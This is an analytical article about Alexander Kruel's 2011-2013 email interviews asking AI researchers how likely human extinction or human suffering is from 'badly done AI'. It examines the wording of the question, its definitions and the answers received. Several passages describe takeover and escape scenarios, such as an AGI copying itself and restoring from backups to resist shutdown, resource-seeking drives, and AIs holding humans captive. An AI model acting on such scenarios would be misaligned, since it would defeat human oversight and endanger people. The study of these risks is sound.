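# Alexander Kruel's survey question on human extinction and human suffering from AI

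## The interviews and the wording of the question

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on the online forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers a short list of questions about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and publishing their replies. One version asked for the probabilities of a "negative" and an "extremely negative" outcome if somebody builds AI badly. Kruel ranked suffering as worse than extinction, using "negative" to mean human extinction and "extremely negative" to mean that humans suffer.

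In early drafts of his email, Kruel described LessWrong as "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". In 2011 it was one of the main places where people argued about whether a machine more intelligent than humans might destroy humanity. Many of its regulars followed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute held that researchers should learn how to make such a machine "friendly" before anyone built it. Kruel was not associated with the institute, and in the final version of his email he told correspondents that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic ties.

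Kruel opened his posts by explaining that he was emailing experts "to raise and estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". The emails mentioned only the estimating. The two aims are hard to combine, since an email meant to make researchers think about a danger is a poor way to find out what they thought before they received it. On the forum, he openly wrote that the point of asking was "to make those people think about risks from AI". One reader told him that this looked a bit sneaky. Another defended the project more modestly as "an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission".

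The email template on the series page at LessWrong describes the survey as "an informal interview for a community blog". The page lists 36 people, mostly AI researchers, with a few outsiders such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. In *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Gyrodiot (2020) dates the interviews to 2011 to 2013 and notes that Kruel never cross-posted some of them to LessWrong.

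Kruel emailed people he had thought of or whom readers had suggested, instead of drawing a sample, and many did not reply. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, was the first person he emailed and never answered. XiXiDu (2011) reported in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that most of the experts had not yet responded and that a few had replied but asked him not to publish their answers. He paraphrased four of those replies anonymously. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, let Kruel publish on condition that he warn readers the answers were "strictly half-baked". The replies are individuals' answers to a stranger, often written in haste, and no percentage in them can be taken as the view of the field.

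### The two-part question

The two-part question reached Shane Legg, a computer scientist who had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, as the second of eight. In its plain form it asked for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". An explanatory remark then put the same thing in symbols:

- P(negative consequences | badly done AI) = ?
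- P(extremely negative consequences | badly done AI) = ?

A bracket below defined "negative" as "human extinction" and "extremely negative" as "humans suffer". When a reader found the layout confusing, Kruel explained that the remarks were a more technical restatement and that Legg had received both parts. Legg therefore had the definitions when he answered that prolonged suffering was quite unlikely.

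The vertical bar marks a conditional probability, so P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. Multiplying this by the probability of B gives the probability of A happening through B. For example, if someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be badly done, and a 50% chance of extinction if it is, their estimate of extinction by that route is 5%.

The question's plain wording and its formula do not quite match on this point. A researcher who expects nobody to build dangerous AI could reasonably give a tiny probability in answer to the wording and a large one in answer to the formula. This version also leaves "badly done" undefined, although both probabilities depend on what it means.

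### How the wording changed

Kruel's question about the worst outcomes went through four main wordings.

| Who received it | Date | What the question asked about | Suffering | "Badly done" | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, Schmidhuber | Published June 2011 | "us being wiped out by badly done AI" | No | Undefined | None |
| LessWrong readers, Legg | Reader survey posted 13 June 2011 | Extinction and "humans suffer", separately | Yes | Undefined | None |
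| Nils Nilsson and others | Late 2011 to early 2012 | "human extinction as a result of badly done AI" | No | Defined | None |
| Last list on the series page | Undated; series ended in 2013 | Human extinction from self-modifying AI | No | Phrase dropped, definition kept | 100 years |

The first wording came from a thread that Kruel started on 10 June 2011, according to the archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for LessWrong. He posted a draft of a letter to Minsky in the thread, with seven questions, and asked readers to improve it. Kruel first asked whether Minsky agreed that risks from AI "have to be taken very seriously", then whether it was important to raise awareness of them. He also quoted a textbook passage on the dangers of a chess program that can alter itself, and recommended the Singularity Institute's work.

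In the revised letter, Kruel dropped both opening questions, the textbook passage and the mention of the institute. Instead of asking about raising awareness, he asked how the current level of awareness compared with the ideal one, which a sceptic could answer without first conceding anything. He moved the question about being "wiped out" from fifth place to first without changing its wording. Franklin and Schmidhuber both answered this shorter list of five questions. A reader in the same thread had suggested Schmidhuber, an AI researcher known for his designs of self-improving programs.

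Suffering entered the questions on 13 June, two days after Kruel published Franklin's answers, when he posted *Survey*, a set of questions for LessWrong readers. A reader complained that several of them could be taken in different ways that would call for "strongly different answers". A set of formulas directly follows the complaint, with the same two definitions that Legg saw, which suggests that the formulas were an attempt to make the questions precise. The only difference in the wording around the definitions is that the readers' version has "Singularity" where Legg's has "consequences". The Singularity was the community's word for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. "Negative Singularity" would at least have been a recognisable phrase to these readers, and the mild label for human extinction may have come from it.

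The two wordings overlapped for a while. Schmidhuber's interview went up on 15 June with the old question, after the new one had appeared in the reader survey. In the comments on the interview, Kruel put his questions to Daniel Burfoot, a LessWrong reader interested in machine learning. Burfoot gave a figure for extinction and wrote that "the other question" was not clear enough to answer meaningfully.

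Kruel had dropped the question about human suffering by the second round of expert interviews. In that round he interviewed Nilsson, a founding figure of AI research at Stanford, and the computer scientists Peter Bentley, David Plaisted and Hector Levesque. The round dates from October 2011 or later, because Nilsson recommended an essay dated 7 October 2011. A fourth round followed on 19 January 2012, according to the date on a link under *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Kruel now asked only for P(human extinction | badly done AI). He also defined "badly done", which Legg's version had not, as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, that is "capable of self-modification" and "not provably non-dangerous". The researcher Abram Demski received the same extinction-only question.

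Kruel did not explain in his account of the revisions why he dropped suffering. Burfoot's puzzlement and the complaint about ambiguity may have been the reason, but this is a guess. He could instead have kept the item and defined it, as he did with "badly done".

Legg's is the only interview in the series known to contain the two-part question. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by a research group that collects forecasts about AI, reports that Kruel asked each interviewee "something like" the extinction-only question. That is a fair description of the later rounds, but not of the question Legg answered. Nilsson's and Levesque's answers therefore can't be compared with Legg's on suffering.

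In the last list, which is still on the series page, the question is about "human extinction within 100 years" as a result of AI capable of self-modification. When the question had no time limit, Schmidhuber answered only for the next few months and Nilsson only for the current century, while Legg pointed out that extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. The 100-year limit only partly solves this problem, because it is missing from the formula beneath the sentence, and it is unclear whether the 100 years run from the date of the interview or from the creation of the AI.

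Kruel also added "if that is even possible" to the phrase about provable safety. Franklin had objected that "proofs occur only in mathematics", and Schmidhuber had said that attempts to allow only provably friendly AI were doomed. The added words at least acknowledged this dispute, which the earlier definition had left out.

Readers clearly influenced other wording on the last list. Several interviewees had trouble with the phrase "human-level" intelligence. Bentley called it largely meaningless, and Nilsson replaced it with his own test, the share of human jobs a machine could do. A commenter proposed defining it as being about as good as humans or better, "perhaps unevenly", at activities such as programming and research. XiXiDu's edit history in *Interview Series On Risks From AI* includes an earlier draft without those words and a later one with them. The extinction question is the same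 in both drafts.

### The complaint that the questions were loaded

Readers worried from the start about the effect of Kruel's emails. In a comment under the Schmidhuber interview, Carl Shulman, a researcher then close to the Singularity Institute, warned Kruel about "souring people on the topic". Shulman argued that a short, unsolicited email from a layman could convey little, yet would be some researchers' first encounter with the idea of AI risk. A bad first impression might keep people from considering Nick Bostrom's forthcoming academic book on the subject.

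Commenters on the second expert round raised the objection again, more sharply and this time about the wording. Paul Christiano, later a well-known researcher on AI alignment, thought some of the questions were likely to make Kruel "seem uninformed", and singled out the one about an AI improving itself to superhuman intelligence within hours or days. He feared that the main effect would be to make researchers less receptive to serious arguments. He recommended condensing four of the questions, including the extinction question, and presenting them in a way that "seems less loaded". He also wanted Kruel to think more about revisions between rounds. Commenters in another thread were ruder and called the style of the letters "crankish".

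The replies from that same round were mixed. Bentley called the discussion "a little silly" and the self-improvement question "rather silly". Nilsson, who received the same questions, called LessWrong's goals "extremely important", and Plaisted wrote that he had long had such questions. Four self-selected respondents are not enough to establish whether the wording put researchers off, and those it put off most presumably did not reply.

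The dispute spread to the LessWrong wiki page about the series. The edit log shows that someone wrote that Kruel had taken "no care" to avoid questions that would invite disdain for the topic. The next edit replaced this sentence with a statement that the community had had the chance to refine the questions before the interviews began. At another point someone described the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out", and a later edit removed the phrase.

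Kruel defended his questions on the page's discussion tab, LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*. He wrote that he had twice asked the community to refine them, first in the Minsky thread and then in a later thread on template questions, and had changed them both times even though he did not agree with every suggestion. He considered the questions "both neutral and to the point". Elsewhere he wrote that he had repeatedly consulted the Singularity Institute about how to answer researchers' replies, and that nobody could ask about this topic "without sounding a bit wacky".

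The drafts support Kruel against the charge of carelessness, since his first revision removed the most leading questions in the letter. It is harder to call the wording neutral, because three of the four versions of the question included the phrase "badly done AI", which invites respondents to picture a failure before estimating how bad it would be. Steve Rayhawk, who had suggested one of the later questions to Kruel, acknowledged the same problem with it. He had meant it partly as a "conceptual speed bump" against unthinking dismissal, but he conceded that a scientific survey would have treated such a potentially leading question as an experimental variable and measured its effect on the other answers. Because Kruel changed the wording between rounds and asked different people each time, the effect of a phrase cannot be separated from the opinions of the people who received it.

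## What extinction, suffering and "badly done AI" mean in the question

### Badly done AI

Kruel later defined "badly done" AI as a self-modifying AGI that is "not provably non-dangerous". Ordinarily, "badly done" describes something that was built carelessly or that fails. Under Kruel's definition, however, a carefully built self-modifying AGI that never harms anyone is still badly done if nobody can prove that it is harmless.

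Demski remarked that AIs fitting this definition arguably existed already, "with few negative consequences", and guessed that Kruel also meant the AI to be roughly human-level. Although the definition begins with "AGI", people also used that term for projects that merely aimed at general intelligence, such as Genifer, a self-improving system Demski had worked on. He also complained that the phrase "badly done" "pushes around the probability", because an AI without any bad consequences was arguably not done badly enough to count. Someone who counts every existing self-modifying program will give a tiny probability of extinction, while someone who reads "badly done" as "disastrous" will give a large one. Demski replaced the phrase with a list of more specific conditions before attempting an estimate.

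The word "provably" is the most problematic. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Pei Wang, who works on general-purpose AI, answered that "only mathematical conclusions can be proved" and that predictions about the world are always fallible. He expected an AI's behaviour to depend on its experience as well as its design, and compared the demand for proof with asking parents to prove that their baby will be ethical. He also asked which discovery had ever been provably non-dangerous, since physics, chemistry and biology have all led to known ways of causing human extinction. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on machine ethics, wanted developers to vet AIs with ordinary testing, but called it a "pipe dream" to define friendliness to the human race, let alone prove it.

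Computer science supports these sceptics only in part. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and gives an informal version of the argument. Suppose a verifier correctly labels every AI as aligned, meaning that its outputs always fit a given set of human values, or as misaligned. Somebody can then write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and behaves badly if the label is "aligned" and well if it is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong about that AI, so no perfect verifier can exist.

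It may still be possible to prove a particular AI safe. Melo and colleagues argue that engineers could build provably aligned systems from parts they have already proved aligned. In one of their designs, a program checks each output and substitutes an approved default if the output fails. The guarantee holds only if the AI always finishes its computation and somebody can write a checking program that captures what humans want. Melo and colleagues regard writing that program as the main practical difficulty.

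*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs. This goes further than Rice's theorem, which allows proofs about individual systems. The paper's use of Gödel's incompleteness theorem matters more for Kruel's definition. For any fixed formal framework strong enough for safety proofs, some AIs could be safe even though the framework contains no proof that they are. If "provably" means provable in that framework, Kruel's definition would count those AIs as badly done.

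In practice the definition excludes very little. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Proofs about ordinary software have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. But a programmer can state a library's security properties exactly, and nobody has yet defined "non-dangerous" as exactly for a machine acting in the world. So the extinction-only question came close to asking how likely extinction is if anyone builds self-modifying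 AGI at all.

One commenter doubted that researchers would know what Kruel meant by "provably friendly", a phrase in a neighbouring question, and admitted not knowing either. Kruel replied that this didn't matter too much, because "their interpretation of the question is the interesting part". He did remove the phrase from that question, which became one about the importance of research on the risks, but he kept "provably" in the question about extinction. Letting people interpret a question for themselves is reasonable in an interview, but it makes their percentages very hard to compare.

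### Human extinction

Legg and William Uther, another interviewee, took extinction to mean killing. Legg wrote about a machine that decides to "get rid of us", and Uther about machines that hunt down all humans, which he did not expect anyone to build. But a machine could kill people without being hostile. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagines a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

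Humans could also disappear without anyone killing them, by choosing to make way for successors. *Will AI cause extinction of humans* (2011), a post on the blog Backreaction from the same summer as Kruel's first interviews, describes replacement by AI as acceptable provided that nobody suffers in the transition, and expresses the hope that the AI will preserve elements of human culture. For readers who find this too abrupt, the post suggests enhancing the human body instead, in which case there may be no clear moment of extinction. Uther similarly asked whether a person with a prosthetic limb or a hearing aid is still "truly human", and if so, why a computer that helps people think should be any different. Someone who welcomes such a future could give human extinction a high probability but object to the label "negative".

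Bostrom's definition differs from Kruel's on successors. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Flourishing successors would be Earth-originating intelligent life, so replacing humans with them would be human extinction but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. A superintelligence that killed everyone would arguably be Earth-originating intelligent life too, yet Bostrom lists that scenario among his "bangs", the sudden disasters in which such life dies out.

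The review article *Extinction of the human species* separates extinction from the wider category of existential risk, which also includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias. It takes its definition from a later paper by Bostrom, which refers to "premature" extinction. Adding "premature" to Kruel's question would have helped Legg, who thought humans would probably die out eventually anyway.

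Commenters on Legg's interview also disagreed about what "extinction" means. One doubted that AI would wipe out humanity, arguing that almost any intelligent agent would see some value in preserving history. Another asked whether humanity would escape "extinction" if an AI kept all the information about humans and could simulate them at will, but mostly chose not to. The first confirmed that they meant "information-theoretic" extinction, but expected some living humans to remain too, as a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem. The second objected that hardly anyone uses the word that way and that most people picture everybody dying in a blast.

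The objection seems right for Kruel's question, because if only records are left, humans are extinct in the sense his respondents would have understood. Conscious simulations are harder to classify. The reader who brought up the value of history also expected AIs to re-enact the period leading up to superintelligence many times. If the people in those re-enactments are conscious and count as human, humanity has survived but can also suffer, so the scenario falls under the suffering part of Kruel's question instead of the extinction part.

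### Humans suffer

Kruel's phrase "humans suffer" sets no minimum for how many humans suffer, how badly or for how long. Humans already suffer, so the literal probability is 100% with or without AI. Even if only suffering caused by badly done AI counts, that has probably happened too. Uther believed that malfunctioning AI systems had already killed people, and linked to a 2007 report about a robot cannon. Legg's version of the question left "badly done" undefined, so a faulty automated gun could count as badly done AI and the harm it causes as human suffering.

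Legg made the question answerable by reading "suffer" as "prolonged suffering", which specifies a duration but no intensity or number of people. Later writers on suffering risks, or s-risks, use a much higher threshold. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, uses a definition that requires suffering "in cosmically significant amounts" by any sentient beings, human or not. Kruel's phrase is far too broad to mean an s-risk, since one injured person satisfies it, and it also leaves out animals and any artificial minds that can suffer.

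In his 2002 paper, Bostrom grades such risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or learn to cope with it. A terminal one kills its victims or drastically and irreversibly reduces their chances of living the life they aspire to, as a life sentence does to one person and permanent enslavement does to a people. He calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal.

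The table applies four definitions to three possible results of an AI takeover.

| What happens | "Humans suffer", read literally | Legg's "prolonged suffering" | Bostrom's existential catastrophe | Suffering on the scale of an s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief, violent takeover from which humanity recovers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lasting oppression of the survivors | Yes | Yes | Yes, if global and permanent | Depends on the numbers |
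| A comfortable life without control | No more than today | No | Yes, if it permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become | No |

Kruel's labels set a low bar for an outcome worse than extinction. An AI that seized power, killed millions of people and lost control again within a month would meet it. Bostrom, by contrast, counts even a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable for humanity, though he calls it extremely horrible and notes that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups.

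Kruel presumably had lasting oppression in mind, and the definitions come closest to agreeing on that case, though they still differ on duration. Thirty years of misery is prolonged by any normal standard, but under Bostrom's definition it is endurable if humanity then recovers.

A future in which humans live comfortably but without control fits neither half of the two-part question, since they are neither extinct nor suffering. It resembles the "crunch" in Bostrom's scheme, in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something greater. Some people consider survival without control more likely than extinction. An alignment researcher quoted anonymously in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity.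 Depending on how much these outcomes overlap, the estimates imply a 60% to 75% chance that humans survive without control. The two-part question would cover those futures only if the survivors were also suffering.

### Whether suffering is worse than extinction

Kruel made a moral judgement by ranking suffering as worse than extinction, although his question appears to ask only for two numbers. Anyone who skipped the bracketed definitions would probably have assumed that extinction was the extreme case.

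The argument for Kruel's ranking is that the dead do not suffer, while some lives may be worse than no life at all. The article *S-Risks* bases this argument on Bostrom's scale. Existential risks are catastrophic because they affect everyone who would otherwise exist and prevent all the value in their lives. An event could be even worse if it created additional beings and made their lives worse than non-existence, which the article calls "a fate worse than extinction". Bostrom's 2002 scale has no level for this, since it classes both everlasting torment for all of humanity and a painless end as global and terminal. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical future suffering and superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* bases the case on an intuition that many people are said to share, that preventing extreme suffering has a particular moral priority.

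The case against the ranking is that if the future would be good on balance, extinction forfeits all of it, while people who survive a terrible period may have descendants who live well. Bostrom writes that existential disasters affect human civilisation "for all time to come", whereas the world wars and the great plagues were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. He acknowledges that this assumes existence is worth having. If it really were better not to exist, he writes, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster.

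Kruel's commenters had a smaller version of the same dispute. One complained that people treat "very bad things" as though they were as bad as extinction, or even were extinction. Another replied that some people might consider the death of half of humanity comparably bad. The first commenter was accusing people of confusion, but as the second pointed out, they may just have different values, and better wording would not remove that difference.

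Extinction and suffering are also different kinds of outcome, not degrees of the same one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures in which humans go extinct could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain. A misaligned AI might kill everyone and then spread through space, causing suffering there on an enormous scale. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs extinction, astronomical suffering and the loss of future happiness against one another, partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase another. For example, preventing extinction also leaves open the possibility that the survivors will be miserable.

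"Humans suffer" could mean a permanent hell or a bad decade. Kruel's ranking is defensible on the first reading, but very few people would accept it on the second.

### Combining the two probabilities

Even with every term settled, a respondent's two answers might not add up to the total risk. Take some invented numbers. Someone thinks that badly done AI would bring a 20% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of suffering. The chance of at least one of them is:

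P(extinction or suffering | badly done AI) = 20% + 5% − P(both | badly done AI)

If the two outcomes exclude each other, the last term is zero and the total is 25%. If all the suffering ends in extinction, the last term is 5% and the total is 20%. Kruel's wording is unclear about which he meant. Legg seems to have treated the outcomes as alternatives, since he thought a machine that wanted to get rid of humans would do it efficiently.

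Both totals assume that somebody has already built badly done AI. If the same person puts the chance of that at 30%, the overall risk from badly done AI is 7.5% in the first case and 6% in the second. Kruel's lists did not include a question about that chance. A commenter on the third expert round suggested splitting each hypothetical into two questions, one about how likely the assumptions are and one about what would follow from them. The first would have covered it.

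The answer also depends on how broadly "badly done" is defined. Suppose the 30% is the chance of AI that is botched in the ordinary sense, and Kruel's later definition raises the chance of "badly done" AI to 90% because it covers nearly every self-modifying AGI. If the additional systems are all harmless, the overall chance of extinction stays at 6% (20% of 30%), but the answer to Kruel's formula falls from 20% to about 6.7% (6% divided by 90%). Two respondents could therefore give different answers while agreeing on how likely AI is to wipe out humanity.

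## What the experts answered

### Legg's answer to the two-part question

Legg is the only expert known to have answered the two-part question. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of "something like human level AI" at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

The two figures differ by a factor of ten, and averaging them into 27.5% would be a mistake because Legg was illustrating how little he knew. He also seems to have changed the condition. Kruel asked about badly done AI, but Legg gave odds for human-level AI in general. If some human-level AI turned out well, the odds for badly done AI would be higher than his figures.

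Even 5% is far above most of the other replies. Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and ranked an engineered pathogen a close second.

He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, though he gave no probability, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of humans would do so "pretty efficiently". He also didn't think people would deliberately design such machines to maximise human suffering.

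The argument from efficiency applies to a machine that aims to exterminate humans, because doing so slowly would waste effort and give them time to resist, but not to one that has a use for humans or merely tolerates them. One reader of Legg's interview wished more people would consider "the fate of humans in a world which does not care for them". The reader who expected AIs to preserve some humans for their historical value agreed that this was a pretty bad scenario.

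Other interviewees described such futures. Michael Dyer, who studied how computers process language, thought humans would survive only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist working on general AI, suggested that even a life-loving AI might "scan and archive our species for using later". In either case, people would depend entirely on how the machines chose to treat them, and how efficiently machines can kill doesn't affect that choice.

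Legg's point about deliberate design depends on who designs the AI. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber predicted that somebody would eventually post code for a self-improving AI that anyone could give any goal. Many users would then give their AIs many different goals, often in conflict with those of other humans. One sadist or dictator with a powerful enough system could deliberately cause great suffering.

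Suffering could also happen without anyone wanting it for its own sake. Threatening to hurt people is a way to extract concessions from anyone who cares about them, including a rival AI, and some threats get carried out. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people might also keep them alive in miserable conditions by mistake, whereas an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to keep them alive.

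In a 2017 paper on superintelligence and astronomical suffering, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. Their examples include simulated minds and subordinate programs that can suffer, which a superintelligence might create as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. This is a good objection to the view that suffering requires a designer who intends it, but it only partly contradicts Legg, because his answer was about humans.

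Legg may still have been right that prolonged human suffering is unlikely, but his two reasons cover only extermination and AI deliberately designed to cause suffering, not captivity, threats, or attempts to help people that go wrong.

Burfoot, the LessWrong reader who answered Kruel's questions in a comment, came closest to giving a second opinion. He thought it "highly unlikely" that an unfriendly AI would be actively malicious. His reasoning resembles Legg's second reason and has the same gap.

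### The answers about extinction

Kruel posted interviews with 28 people on LessWrong. Gyrodiot lists eight more people, including Gowers and Wasserman, whose interviews Kruel published only elsewhere. Ten of the 28, including Legg, gave a numerical probability of extinction. The table gives the other nine probabilities and the clearest verbal answers to the extinction-only question.

| Respondent | What the question asked about | Answer |
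|---|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Being "wiped out" by badly done AI | "Low for the next few months" |
| Stan Franklin | Being "wiped out" by badly done AI | "Tiny", on current evidence |
| Pat Hayes, AI researcher | Extinction from badly done AI | Zero |
| Michael Littman, AI researcher | Extinction from badly done AI | "Epsilon", a mathematician's term for a tiny quantity |
| Nils Nilsson | Extinction from badly done AI | 0.01% this century |
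| Tim Finin, computer scientist | Extinction from badly done AI | 0.001, or 0.1% |
| Abram Demski | Extinction from badly done AI | About 0.001, or 0.1% |
| Brandon Rohrer, engineer | Extinction from badly done AI | Under 1% |
| Hector Levesque | Extinction from badly done AI | "Low" |
| Donald Loveland, computer scientist | Extinction from badly done AI | "Ultimately 95%", including gradual replacement |
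| Richard Carrier, historian | Extinction from badly done AI | Effectively zero for extermination, over 90% for voluntary replacement |
| Paul Cohen, AI researcher | Extinction from self-modifying AI | "Near zero" |
| Peter Gacs, computer scientist | Extinction from self-modifying AI, within 100 years as published | Near 1% |
| Michael Dyer | Extinction from self-modifying AI, within 100 years as published | No figure, but 100% for loss of human dominance |
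| Monica Anderson, AI researcher | Extinction from self-modifying AI, within 100 years as published | 0.00% |

At least one of the last three may have received the question without the 100-year limit. Kruel noted that he added the limit after Kevin Korb, a specialist in Bayesian reasoning, objected in his answers that the probability of human extinction "sometime or other is 1". Gacs had answered an older version of a neighbouring question, so he may have received the older version of this one too. He wrote that at least some humans would find ways to survive "for some more centuries", which would be an odd answer to a question about the next hundred years.

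Loveland thought humans were safe from an AI takeover this century. His 95%, which looks like the most alarming answer in the series, referred to a long process in which superior artificial minds replace humans. He attributed this process to "generalized evolution" as well as to bad AI, and wrote that in that sense "all AI is badly done AI".

Kruel's formula, P(human extinction | badly done AI), allowed this reading. Taken literally, it is the chance that humans ever go extinct, from any cause, if somebody builds badly done AI. With no time limit, that chance is close to 100%. Kruel later changed "human extinction" to "human extinction by AI", which at least specified the cause.

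### Why most of the estimates were low

AI Impacts concludes that most respondents seemed to find extinction from human-level AI implausible. This fits the LessWrong interviews, where by a rough count 18 of the 28 people gave a very low figure or called extinction by AI unlikely. That count includes Carrier, because he expected replacement to be voluntary. The 18 gave quite different reasons, and some of these don't address the question Kruel asked.

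Several respondents thought that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about, or that something else would kill us first. Cohen began his answer with "From where I sit today" and expected people to destroy the research base that could produce intelligent machines. Levesque thought other dangers, such as climate problems, were so much more likely that if humans survived them all, "surviving the result of AI work would be comparatively easy". These are reasons to give AI a low priority in 2011 or 2012, but they are of little use in estimating the probability of extinction in Kruel's formula, which assumed that somebody had already built the AI.

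Hayes compared a superintelligent question-answering system to an "unworldly boffin" who thinks about whatever people ask and has no desires. He thought such a system would have neither the ambition nor the means to change the world. Uther likewise wrote that researchers were building "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation".

A reader replied that Hayes's boffin would be dangerous because it cared only about the answer. Given a hard enough question, it would seek more computing power and make more copies of itself, much like the machine in Bostrom's example that turns the solar system into a calculator. Hayes and the reader disagreed about whether a very capable system would acquire resources for its task or just work with the hardware it has.

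Kruel's view on this was closer to Hayes's than his project might suggest. In the comments on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, a reader complained that the researchers didn't know Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Kruel replied that he had read the paper and found it unconvincing. He argued that anyone who starts by assuming a machine that takes every goal to its logical extreme has already assumed the conclusion. He thought most researchers wanted tools instead, and that any such machine would come after a long series of earlier designs.

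Another reader liked the point but expected designers to want such a machine if they could get one, with a goal like "maximize my company's profits". That seems a fair reply, because Kruel's objection shows that the danger depends on what people build, and people have a reason to build a profitable design.

Others expected that people could switch the machine off. Anderson, who founded a company to do AI research, wrote that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the latest model. Laurent Orseau, another AGI researcher, was less sure, pointing out that an AGI could copy itself, restore itself from backups and send emails in anyone's name, which would make it very hard to destroy. He still expected the risk of extinction to be "pretty low" if people took it seriously, because he thought they would test such a system thoroughly and that the AGI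 would usually benefit from compromise.

Nilsson's answer is the hardest to explain. He gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance that human-level AI would make itself superhuman in under five years. Yet he put the chance of extinction this century at one in ten thousand. A reader called the combination odd. Another replied that Nilsson was imagining automated workers, and that the goal of a machine supplying an office is to fill orders for paperclips, not to maximise the number in existence. Nilsson had said he was using his jobs test as the measure of superhuman intelligence, which supports this reading.

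Some experts who gave low estimates of extinction were not confident that humans would stay in charge. Dyer considered the loss of human dominance certain. Gacs thought humans might become irrelevant, which would make eradicating them unimportant. One of the anonymous experts whom Kruel paraphrased under the Schmidhuber interview said the biggest risk was that people would become so dependent on AI that they lost their cognitive abilities.

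### Demski's multiplication

Demski showed his working. He described a human-level AGI that would very probably cause human extinction if it met five conditions, and gave each a rough probability:

- It is autonomous, with long-term goals of its own: 0.1
- It has not been socialised: 0.1
- It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet: 0.9
- It has a goal that implies human extinction: 0.5
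- It has no peers of similar ability: 0.1

The product is 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. Demski raised this to 0.001 to allow for scenarios he had left out. His first version included an extra factor of 0.1, and he rounded the result to 0.0001. A reader caught the error, and the published answer rose tenfold.

Multiplying the five numbers is valid only if each is the probability of that condition given that the earlier ones hold. Demski called his method naive, and his explanation suggests that the conditions are connected. He expected AIs with similarly capable peers to be better socialised, so an AI that hasn't been socialised is more likely to be alone. If its chance of being alone were 0.5 instead of 0.1, and its chance of having a deadly goal were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the product would rise to 0.00405 with the first three numbers unchanged. That is nine times Demski's figure.

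Demski also made an error in the other direction, which made his estimate too high. His product is the probability that all five conditions hold, but he said that extinction would then be likely, not certain. He should have also multiplied by the probability of extinction if all five conditions hold.

Demski himself raised the most serious doubt about the result. He had multiplied together a list of things that might reduce the risk, "so that the risk gets smaller and smaller", and he wondered whether he had found so many because he was looking for them. He had a personal reason to look, since he worked on AI and a few years earlier had rejected a condition set by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's leading thinker, that he keep any breakthrough in logic secret. Shortly after rejecting it, he wrote up a risk estimate to prove to himself that he was being rational. The estimate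 came out "just barely" in favour of continuing his research.

### Carrier's two kinds of badly done AI

Carrier supported the Singularity Institute's work but gave some of the lowest probabilities in the series. He divided badly done AI into two types. The first has more power than its makers intended and causes trouble, perhaps including deaths, before people bring it under control. The second is powerful enough to stop people from taking its power away.

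Carrier put the chance of involuntary extinction from the first type of AI below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. A reader pointed out that this is close to true by definition, since Carrier had described the first type as AI that humans defeat. Carrier put the chance at 33% to 67% if the second type arose, but he thought the chance of it arising was below 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying the two gives a probability of extinction from the second type of less than 0.67 × 10⁻²⁰.

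His reason was that AI depends on power stations, servers and networks that people can shut down or bomb. He thought an AI would need a lot of time to build its own, and that people would notice and stop it. He expected that by the time AIs had independent factories and power supplies, humans would be turning into machines.

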